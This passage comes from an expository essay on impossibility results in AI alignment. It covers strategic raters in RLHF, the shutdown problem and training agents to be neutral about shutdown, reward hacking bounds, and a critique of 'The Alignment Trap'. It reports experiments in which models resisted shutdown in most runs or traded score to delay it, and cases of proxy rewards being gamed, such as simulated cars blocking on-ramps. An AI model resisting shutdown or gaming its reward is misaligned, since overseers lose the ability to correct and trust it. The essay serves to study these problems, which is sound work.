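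One rater who lies can do great damage if the developer estimates each rater's weights separately and maximises the average. Suppose ten raters are choosing between two answers. Nine of them give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. The tenth cares only about mentions of a certain brand, also with a weight of 1. Answer A has an accuracy of 1. Answer B has an accuracy of 0, a brand score of 0.01, and one unit of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about.

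The true total utility is 9 for A and 0.01 for B. If the tenth rater reports the brand preference but also labels pairs as if exclamation marks had a weight of 10, the reported totals become 9 for A and slightly over 10 for B. The developer then picks B, so the group's true utility falls from 9 to 0.01 while the liar gains 0.01. The lie works because the liar labels more consistently than the honest raters. When two answers differ by one unit of accuracy, an honest rater with a weight of 1 picks the more accurate one 73% of the time, while the liar picks the answer with more exclamation marks almost every time. The example requires honest preferences to be weak compared with the largest weight a rater may claim.

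Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, even with unlimited data. If every answer has a feature of its own, raters can hold any ranking, and Gibbard's theorem applies. In the earlier example, a hundred raters have different favourites but share a second choice. Suppose they value their favourites at 1, the shared answer at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. The shared answer then has a total utility of nearly 100, and a dictator's favourite about 1. Rules with two fixed answers don't help, because the designer must choose the two before knowing which answer the raters share.

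Random dictatorship matches this bound if all utilities are between 0 and 1 and everyone values their favourite at 1. Each of the k raters has at least a 1/k chance of getting their favourite, so the expected total utility is at least 1, and the best possible total is at most k.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the domain and accept approximate honesty. Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that best explains a rater's labels:

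1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's own labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater used. Its size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median of each feature's weight across raters. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy by its utility under the candidate median that is worst for it.
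5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The proof of honesty assumes that the average feature values that policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions. The developer can then set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy maximizes a feature if its median weight is positive and minimizes it if the median is negative, so the raters are in effect holding a separate majority vote on each feature.

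If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, raters would gain nothing by lying, for the same reason that medians are strategy-proof on several separable dimensions.

Estimation errors bring back a small incentive to lie, because they can give the median the wrong sign. A rater might exaggerate to protect against this, although Kleine Buening and colleagues show that exaggerating in the true direction does not worsen their bound on the group's loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i gains at most

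c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where c is a constant and κᵢ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the features of possible policies. The comparisons have to cover every policy, not just the best one, because a lie might lead to any of them.

If all raters are honest, the stated bound on the average utility lost is

c · √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only, for the rater whose data cover it worst. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from estimation errors. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must label about four times as many pairs. The factor k may come from the method of proof, though. If every estimate of a weight is off by at most some amount, the median is off by at most that amount too, however many raters there are.

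The first term has a more serious problem. The proof relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches the mean as the number of raters grows, which is false if preferences are skewed. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the algorithm minimises a feature it should maximise, and adding raters doesn't help. The algorithm therefore converges to the best policy only if the median and mean agree, at least in sign.

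### How realistic the assumptions are

The box assumption excludes ordinary trade-offs. Suppose an answer can be thorough or brief but not both. Three raters give thoroughness and brevity these weights:

| Rater | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

The medians are 3 and 4, so the developer chooses the brief answer. If rater 1 reports 5 and 0 instead, the medians become 5 and 4, and rater 1 gets the thorough answer they prefer. Taking medians doesn't prevent manipulation here because the developer can't decide the two features separately.

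The data requirements are also heavy, because reward models often use hundreds of features. With 768 features, each rater must make 76,800 comparisons for √(d/n) to equal 0.1, compared with 500 for five features. The constant c makes this worse, because it includes a factor of 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is an upper limit on the size of a rater's utility for an answer. For R = 5, this factor is about 150.

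The definition of honesty also limits which lies the theorem covers. Raters may pretend to have different weights, but they must then label every pair as someone with those weights would. A real rater could label honestly except when a particular politician comes up, and the theorem does not cover that lie unless some set of weights would produce the same labels.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) keep the linear utilities but avoid the box assumption. Their system faces a series of choices, each between two options, and picks one with a probability that depends on its reward model. Each person's welfare is the average over these choices, so preferences about different choices are separable. They prove that settling each choice by a vote is strategy-proof, as long as an extra vote for an option never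 makes the system less likely to pick it.

Ordinary RLHF has this property if raters label without noise and the training choices match those the system will face. It then gives everyone the same expected utility as picking a rater at random for each choice and following their preference. Under noisy labelling, a rater can gain by choosing their preferred option more consistently than an honest rater would. The result also requires the system to choose randomly between two options, so it does not cover a chatbot that picks the highest-scoring answer from a large set. The Borda count's vulnerability to lying matters in that case.

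Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly and the majority slightly prefers the opposite. It lost only a limited fraction in each of their four tests, which used people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators, whose preferences the researchers described with 15 features. Some of these annotators would still have been better off with random choices. The researchers did not measure how much their linear features leave out.

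It is also unclear how many raters are strategic. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that work on annotators' incentives typically assumes a pool of contracted professionals. These professionals may care little about how the chatbot turns out, and carelessness may be a bigger problem than lying. An organised group can more easily influence feedback from ordinary users, but a developer may have only a few labels from each user, far too few to estimate their weights separately.

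### Paying raters for honesty

Developers can also change raters' incentives with money. One approach from economics charges participants for the effect their reports have on everyone else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use such charges when fine-tuning a model on several parties' reward models. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so their algorithm doesn't use them.

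A simpler scheme pays a bonus for correct answers to hidden check questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports a trial with 90 annotators, who earned the bonus only if they got every check question right. For half of them, the check questions were real comparisons whose answers a reward model predicted with more than 99.99% confidence. The other half got "instructed" check questions. The real comparisons better separated careful annotators from careless ones. The scheme rewards effort more than honesty, since a strategic rater can answer the obvious questions correctly and lie about the contested ones.

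Peer prediction is designed for questions without a known answer. It pays raters according to how their reports relate to those of other raters. Paying for simple agreement would encourage raters in the minority to report the majority view. More careful schemes therefore reward agreement only beyond what would occur by chance, so someone who always gives the popular answer earns nothing extra.

Under most such schemes, honesty gives a rater the highest average score. But companies often pay a bonus for scores above some threshold, and the report with the highest average score may not have the best chance of reaching it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires that honesty give at least as good a chance as dishonesty of reaching every possible threshold. The paper shows that no existing scheme achieves this without strong assumptions,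 and presents one that does when there are only two possible answers, as in a comparison without ties.

These payments must also outweigh whatever a rater hopes to gain by influencing the model. Approximate strategy-proofness could reduce the payments needed. If lying can gain a rater at most 0.02, an expected penalty worth slightly more than that is enough to deter it. But the penalty has to depend on whether the rater lied, and when the question is one of taste or politics, the company can judge that only from the raters' own reports.

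## Giving up a complete ranking

Arrow's social ordering condition requires the group to rank every pair of options and to treat ties consistently, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. A designer can drop the rule about ties and require only that strict preferences be transitive, meaning that if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C.

### Vetoes in place of a dictator

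The proof of Arrow's theorem repeatedly splits a decisive group in two, with one part ranking the options ABC and the other BCA, until one person is left. Both parts put B above C, so the collective ranking does too, and Arrow's full transitivity condition then forces one part to prevail. If only strict preferences have to be transitive, the collective ranking can tie A with both B and C while keeping B above C. Neither part then prevails, so the splitting can stop before it reaches a single person.

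The people left at that point form an oligarchy. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, some group can always impose any strict preference its members share. Each member also has a veto, so if one of them prefers A to B, the collective ranking can't put B above A. If the group has only one member, that person is a dictator. John Weymark later proved a similar result for rules that leave some pairs unranked instead of calling them tied.

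If the rule treats all raters alike, everyone belongs to the oligarchy, and one answer ranks above another only when nobody disagrees. For the three raters whose majorities cycle, all three answers tie, which seems fair. But if 99 of 100 raters prefer a correct answer to a false one and the last rater prefers the false one, those answers also tie, so the ranking gives a company no reason to train its chatbot to give the correct one. With hundreds of raters, the rule would leave almost every pair of answers tied.

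### A cycle of populations

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that the field's impossibility theorems, which involve no voters, apply to any AI system with a fixed objective function, because such a function scores every outcome and therefore ranks them all.

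One of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four demands:

- *Dominance addition.* Adding people whose lives are worth living, while making everyone else better off, does not make a population worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* Take a group with high welfare and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough people are at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.
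- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- *Quality.* Some population of people with equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose a million people with a welfare of 100 satisfy the quality demand, a welfare of 3 or less makes a life barely worth living, and 100 million extra people are enough for inequality aversion. We can then build a chain of four populations:

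| Population | Who exists | Comparison with the previous population |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 million people at 100 | |
| X | 1 million at 101 and 100 million at 1 | At least as good (dominance addition) |
| Y | 101 million at 2 | At least as good (inequality aversion) |
| Z | 101 million at 3 | Better (egalitarian dominance) |

By transitivity, Z is better than W. But the quality demand requires W to be at least as good as Z, so no complete ranking satisfies all four demands. A system that maximises total welfare violates the quality demand, and one that maximises average welfare violates dominance addition, since the average falls from 100 in W to about 2 in X. Eckersley adds that learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking.

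The proof requires comparing populations of different sizes. A system whose decisions can't affect how many people exist never has to compare W with the other three, so this cycle can't arise. Eckersley considers a related reply, that today's systems make only small changes to the world, and answers that small decisions can violate the same principles. For example, a system that allocates doctors' time affects how long people live and how many children they have. Such effects do occur, but Eckersley doesn't work through a case where such a system must violate one of the demands.

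### Leaving populations unranked

Eckersley proposes objectives that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and proves that leaving just one pair in the cycle unranked is never enough, because the other three comparisons rank that pair by transitivity. For example, if W is no better than X, X is no better than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then W must be worse than Z. At least two of the four pairs must therefore be left unranked. One solution is to leave W unranked against X, Y and Z, while still ranking Z above Y and Y at least as high as X.

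Allowing populations to be unranked also weakens the demands, because "not worse" no longer means "at least as good". Dominance addition requires only that X is not worse than W, so leaving the two unranked fully satisfies it. Leaving W and Z unranked does not satisfy quality, which requires W to be at least as good as Z. Eckersley calls this uncertain satisfaction, because the ranking neither contradicts nor meets the demand.

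The second proposal assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four demands, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle with n + 1 steps, at least one step must have a probability of violation of 1/(n + 1) or more. A longer cycle therefore requires less doubt about each demand.

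The system still has to do something when it can't rank its options. Eckersley lists several possibilities: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to settle the question. None is ideal. Doing nothing, for example, has consequences that the system may also be unable to rank. If the system can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could take the most likely one when it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

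Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents whose objectives are uncertain will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper proves neither conjecture. There are theorems and experiments on the narrower question of whether an agent will let people switch it off.

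### Three theorems about a shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is hard. They concern trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories.

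In the setting of the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing, or try to cause it. These actions cost nothing and change only the probability that someone presses the button. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available;
- it predicts its own next choice and takes this into account;
- it doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button;
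- moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to get the button pressed.

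The second theorem shows that a useful agent will often have such a preference. It assumes that preferences are transitive, don't depend on what else is available, and are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Under these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It can run for a short or a long time and find between 0 and 5 facts in either case, and for a given length it prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. For each short run, there can therefore be at most one long run that the agent finds equally good. The agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run.

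The third theorem keeps the assumptions of the second and adds that the agent cares only about when the button is pressed and how well it does at each step. If the agent is also willing to give up something now for a larger gain later, it will sometimes make a sacrifice to prevent or cause a later shutdown. For example, suppose it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and sees finding nothing at the second step as no better than being shut down. It would then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. More patient agents make larger sacrifices.

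#### Which assumption to drop

Thornley goes through the assumptions and finds none that is easy to give up. Making agents impatient also makes them less useful. Training them to dislike manipulating the button may only teach them to avoid the methods that came up in training. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting an agent's utility function so that it is always indifferent to the button. The agent's preferences then depend on its options, and it has no reason to keep the button working.

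In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also object to defying it. Once asked, the agent would therefore no longer be indifferent to manipulating the button. This objection works for agents that already care about people's wishes, but Thornley wants a safeguard for agents whose training has given them the wrong goals.

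Thorstad also considers the experimental evidence for shutdown resistance too limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. GPT-5, Grok 4 and o3 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

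### No preference about length

Thornley proposes dropping completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls the target "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. In the example, it prefers a short run with 5 facts to one with 4, but has no preference within any of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run.

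Here a preference is a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that satisfies POST therefore picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

Thornley argues that the agent would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside training it rarely knows how long it will run and so chooses between lotteries over lengths. The goal is for the agent to be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to move probability from one length to another. More precisely, if two lotteries allow the same lengths, and the first is better for some length and at least as good for all others, the agent chooses the first.

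An expanded write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a follow-up on training such agents, gives the example of an AI drafting a speech for a mayor:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time delaying it | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score would delay shutdown. A neutral agent would not, because its draft would be worse whenever shutdown came.

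POST doesn't imply neutrality without further assumptions. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) compare an agent that satisfies POST but isn't neutral to someone who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to eliminate this self-defeating behaviour, but call the argument somewhat speculative. They also assume that resisting shutdown always uses some resources.

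### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues first tested this with simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. A game lasted four moves, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one.

Agents played the same game in series of 64 rounds, and their reward for a coin of value c in round i was

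λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could have collected at that length, and λ was 0.9. If the agent chose a long game in the first round, choosing long again would multiply its reward by 0.95, and choosing short would multiply it by 1.05. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't deliberately alternate. The researchers prove that every optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at that length.

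Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to neural networks, which they trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested on 200 grids not used in training. Both studies measured neutrality by the entropy of the choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths equally often. Usefulness was the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose.

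| Agents | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| New grids, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| New grids, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The new reward made agents more useful on grids they had not seen in training, although the ordinary reward worked better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduced overfitting.

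However, this measure of usefulness leaves out the benefit of playing longer. On the first grid, an agent that always plays the long game can collect 3 per game, while one that splits its games evenly averages 2.5. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. If a long game were worth 1,000, a neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument, which they have not yet tested, that neutral agents would still work well in an uncertain world because they would act as if they couldn't affect when shutdown happens.

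#### Language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice descriptions of such games. On 1,000 new questions, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times. They then gave it 100 questions in which it could increase its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so 47% of the time, an improvement on the 91% for a model trained with the ordinary reward. However, a model that had only learned to choose at random would do so about 50% of the time.

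The expanded write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 questions about everyday tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long run. The researchers then gave the models 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, where delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length:

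| Model | Mean probability of delaying shutdown | Questions where delaying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0.0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, because both models ended up well below 0.5. The training questions involved no probabilities of shutdown, so the models also generalised to a new kind of choice. But full neutrality would require a probability of 0. If a company samples its model's answers, as is usual, the trained Qwen would still accept a lower score to delay shutdown about three times in ten. The questions also stated all the scores and probabilities, which an agent doing real work would have to estimate.

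### Exploitation and completion

Unranked options can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose the fact-finding agent is due to have a short run with 5 facts. It may accept a swap for a long run with 5 facts because it has no preference between the two. It may then swap the long run for a short run with 4 facts, which it ranks below the run it started with. Similarly, a system that treats unranked populations as equally good could move from Z to W and then to Y, although it ranks Y below Z.

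An agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. After giving up the short run with 5 facts, it would refuse the short run with 4. Sami Petersen developed a formal approach to avoiding such losses in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes as a complement to Thornley's proposal.

But once the agent follows this rule, it keeps the long run rather than taking the short run with 4 facts, as if it preferred the long run. If enough past choices constrain it this way, it may behave as though its preferences were complete, and Thornley's second and third theorems could apply again.

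An agent may also have a reason to fill the gaps in advance. John Wentworth and David Lorell made an argument of this kind in 2023. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations, each with probability 1/2:

1. It is due to have a short run with 4 facts, but can switch to a long run with 5.
2. It is due to have a long run with 4 facts, but can switch to a short run with 5.

The agent has no preference in either situation considered alone. But if it plans to switch in both, it still has an even chance of a short or a long run, and it finds 5 facts instead of 4 whichever run it gets. Its neutrality therefore leads it to prefer this plan, which delays shutdown in the first situation and hastens it in the second.

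Some ways of filling the gaps aren't dangerous. Cullen and colleagues describe a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which an agent adds up its expected utility at each possible length, without weighting by how likely that length is. In the speech example, leaving shutdown alone scores 4 + 9 = 13 and delaying it scores 3 + 8 = 11. The sum ranks all lotteries that allow the same lengths, so a series of swaps among them can't leave the agent with something it ranks lower. Because the sum doesn't include the probabilities of the different lengths, the agent gains nothing by changing only those probabilities.

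This doesn't fully answer the argument about planning ahead, because the plan to switch scores 5 + 5 = 10 and the plan to stay scores 4 + 4 = 8. An agent that considers only the choice in front of it has no reason to follow the plan to switch, but an agent that can commit beforehand does. The language-model tests provide no evidence about which kind of agent this training produces, because each question offered a single choice.

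## Theorems about all possible policies

Some impossibility theorems cover every policy an AI system could have. They include the claims that any imperfect reward function ranks some policies wrongly and that almost no policies are safe. For these theorems, restricting the domain means restricting the set of policies.

### Hackable rewards

Developers can rarely write down the true reward function, the one that captures everything they want, so they train on a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this could go wrong. They write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average, and call a true reward and a proxy hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

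J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

A proxy and a true reward function are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. This can't happen if either function is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all stochastic policies, every other pair is hackable.

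They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy leaves out the kitchen. This is harmless if the robot follows fixed plans, because a plan that cleans more of the two counted rooms never cleans fewer rooms in total. It can cause harm if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 2 on the true reward and 1 on the proxy. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.9, and nothing otherwise, scores 1.8 on both. The second plan is worse but scores higher on the proxy.

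### Three policies and their mixtures

A support chatbot might have three policies. Policy A solves customers' problems, B gives partial help, and C is useless. The company's proxy counts only solved problems.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Half A, half C | 5 | 0.5 |

On the set {A, B, C} the proxy is unhackable, since it ties B with C but doesn't reverse the order of any two policies. Once the chatbot can mix policies, the proxy ranks a half-and-half mixture of A and C above B, although B is better.

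Repairing the proxy requires giving B exactly the right value. Suppose the proxy gives A a value of 1, C a value of 0, and B a value of p. If p is 0.5, a mixture with 55% A and 45% C beats B on the proxy but has a true value of 5.5, below B's 6. If p is 0.7, a mixture with 65% A and 35% C loses to B on the proxy but has a true value of 6.5. Only p = 0.6 avoids all reversals, and the proxy is then equivalent to the true reward. The general proof also relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Two such sums can agree on every comparison in a region with volume only if they rank everything there identically.

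Skalse and colleagues also prove that every finite set of policies has a non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if policy B behaved exactly like a mixture of 60% policy A and 40% policy C, its value would be 60% of the way from C's to A's under every reward function, so no proxy could tie B with C without tying all three.

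A language model stores its weights with finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many policies and the finite theorem applies. But the theorem is little help to a developer who doesn't know the true reward, because its proof builds the proxy by adjusting the true reward until two policies tie. A proxy learned from data can still misrank some of the enormous number of policies.

Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help either, because Skalse and colleagues show that any set of near-optimal policies still has volume. But the reversals may be small. In the example, a mixture that scores at least 0.99 on the proxy uses A at least 99% of the time, so its true value is at least 9.9. Fully optimising the proxy leads to A, the best policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals that reduce the true value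 by less than some ε. If the proxy is within c of the true value for every policy, no reversal can reduce the true value by more than 2c.

### Staying close to a base policy

That last condition is often unrealistic. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that proxies can be very wrong in situations that rarely arise before training. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive roughly as humans do. Autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck.

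Laidlaw and colleagues therefore ask for less. They require the proxy to have a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and count a result as reward hacking only if the trained policy does worse than the base policy. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the reward under it. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. For a chatbot answering one prompt, it is the sum of π(y)²/π₀(y) over all answers y, minus 1, where π₀ is the base policy.

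The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error can contribute at most √χ² times its standard deviation to a policy's proxy gain. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the penalty is 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.45 then guarantees a true gain of about 0.19, but a proxy gain of 0.25 doesn't guarantee any true gain.

The set of policies within a fixed χ² limit has nonzero volume, so the proxy still misranks some of them. The guarantee is possible because it covers only comparisons with the base policy.

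Laidlaw and colleagues tested such limits in simulations, using a larger reward model as the "true" reward for the chatbot. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
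| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The penalty results use the best penalty strength, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess. In the pandemic simulation, even the χ² penalty achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

### Whether training imposes such a limit

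The usual penalty in RLHF uses the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers. It can stay small even when rare behaviour changes a lot. If training raises the probability of one bad answer from one in a billion to 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.15, while χ² is about 100,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the proxy occasionally gives enormous scores and a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward within any KL limit, however small. A different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, prevents this under conditions on how heavy the tail is.

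Some training sets no explicit limit on how far a model can move from its starting point. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the KL penalty is optional in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks answers to problems in areas such as mathematics or coding. Models may stay fairly close to their starting point anyway. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled answers before and after such training and found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one. The training mostly made models more reliable on questions they could already solve.

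That kind of closeness does not prevent hacking, because the base model may already produce the bad answer occasionally. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about proxy errors, which can be rare before optimisation and common after it. Tighter limits also have a drawback. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that KL penalties and early stopping restrict all progress on the proxy, whether the reward is legitimately earned or hacked.

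### The claim that safe policies have no volume

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that perfectly safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible. The paper makes four assumptions:

- the system can implement any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs;
- a safe system causes no catastrophe on any input, however unlikely;
- a higher error rate never lowers the risk;
- the acceptable error rate falls towards zero as capability grows.

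One of its main theorems is about ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, x). It states that the set of weights that make such a network robustly safe has measure zero, meaning it fills no volume in the space of all possible weights.

Measure zero is a natural result for an exact target. A single point on a line has length zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution will almost surely miss it. But the points within 0.01 of the target form an interval of length 0.02. Yao's definition of robust safety already allows a range of values, because it requires a safety margin of at least ε, not exactly ε.

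Yao's proof changes a safe network's weights in whichever direction reduces the margin, to show that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close by. This works only if the network is at the edge of the safe set. Suppose a car must start braking at least 50 metres from an obstacle, and its one adjustable weight, which sets that distance, is 60. Changing the weight to 59.9 reduces the margin but leaves the car safe. Yao states that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so any network above the minimum is surrounded by other safe networks, and the safe set has nonzero volume if even one such network exists.

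Yao also offers a theorem that tolerating errors makes no difference. For any tolerance ε, its proof takes a smaller tolerance δ at which the safe set has measure zero, then treats the policies within ε as a subset of those within δ. The inclusion runs the other way, since everything within 0.001 of a target is also within 0.01. In the paper's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below a tolerance of 0.01. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but a sample of 1,000 random linear policies would contain at least one within that tolerance about 98% of the time.

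Yao also argues by counting functions. There are 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions of m input bits. If only one is safe, that is 1 in 65,536 for four bits and about 1 in 10^308 for ten. This assumes that every input has only one right output. If instead only two of the 16 four-bit inputs are dangerous and either output is fine for the others, a quarter of all functions are safe.

### Training is not a random draw

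Training could still find safe policies even if they occupied only a tiny volume. Ordinary training produced Pythia 31M, a very small language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that random weights would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of reproducing its behaviour to within a KL divergence of 0.01.

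Yao replies with a theorem that a generic training path never meets the safe set. The theorem assumes that training does not aim at the set and that the set is even thinner than measure zero implies, with at least two fewer dimensions than the surrounding space in the smooth case. Gradient descent on (x − 3)² + (y − 4)², by contrast, aims at its target, a single point in a plane that a random curve would miss. If it starts from the origin with a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The path never reaches the target exactly, but after 28 steps it is within 0.01, which is enough if the definition of safety allows that tolerance.

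However, the loss function has to steer training towards safety, and hackable proxies are a reason to doubt that it does. Volume may also matter among policies that do equally well in training, since Scherlis and Belrose favour the hypothesis that training tends to find solutions that occupy more volume. It would be concerning if most policies that fit the training data would behave badly in new situations, but Yao's theorems don't establish that they would.

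### Universal approximators

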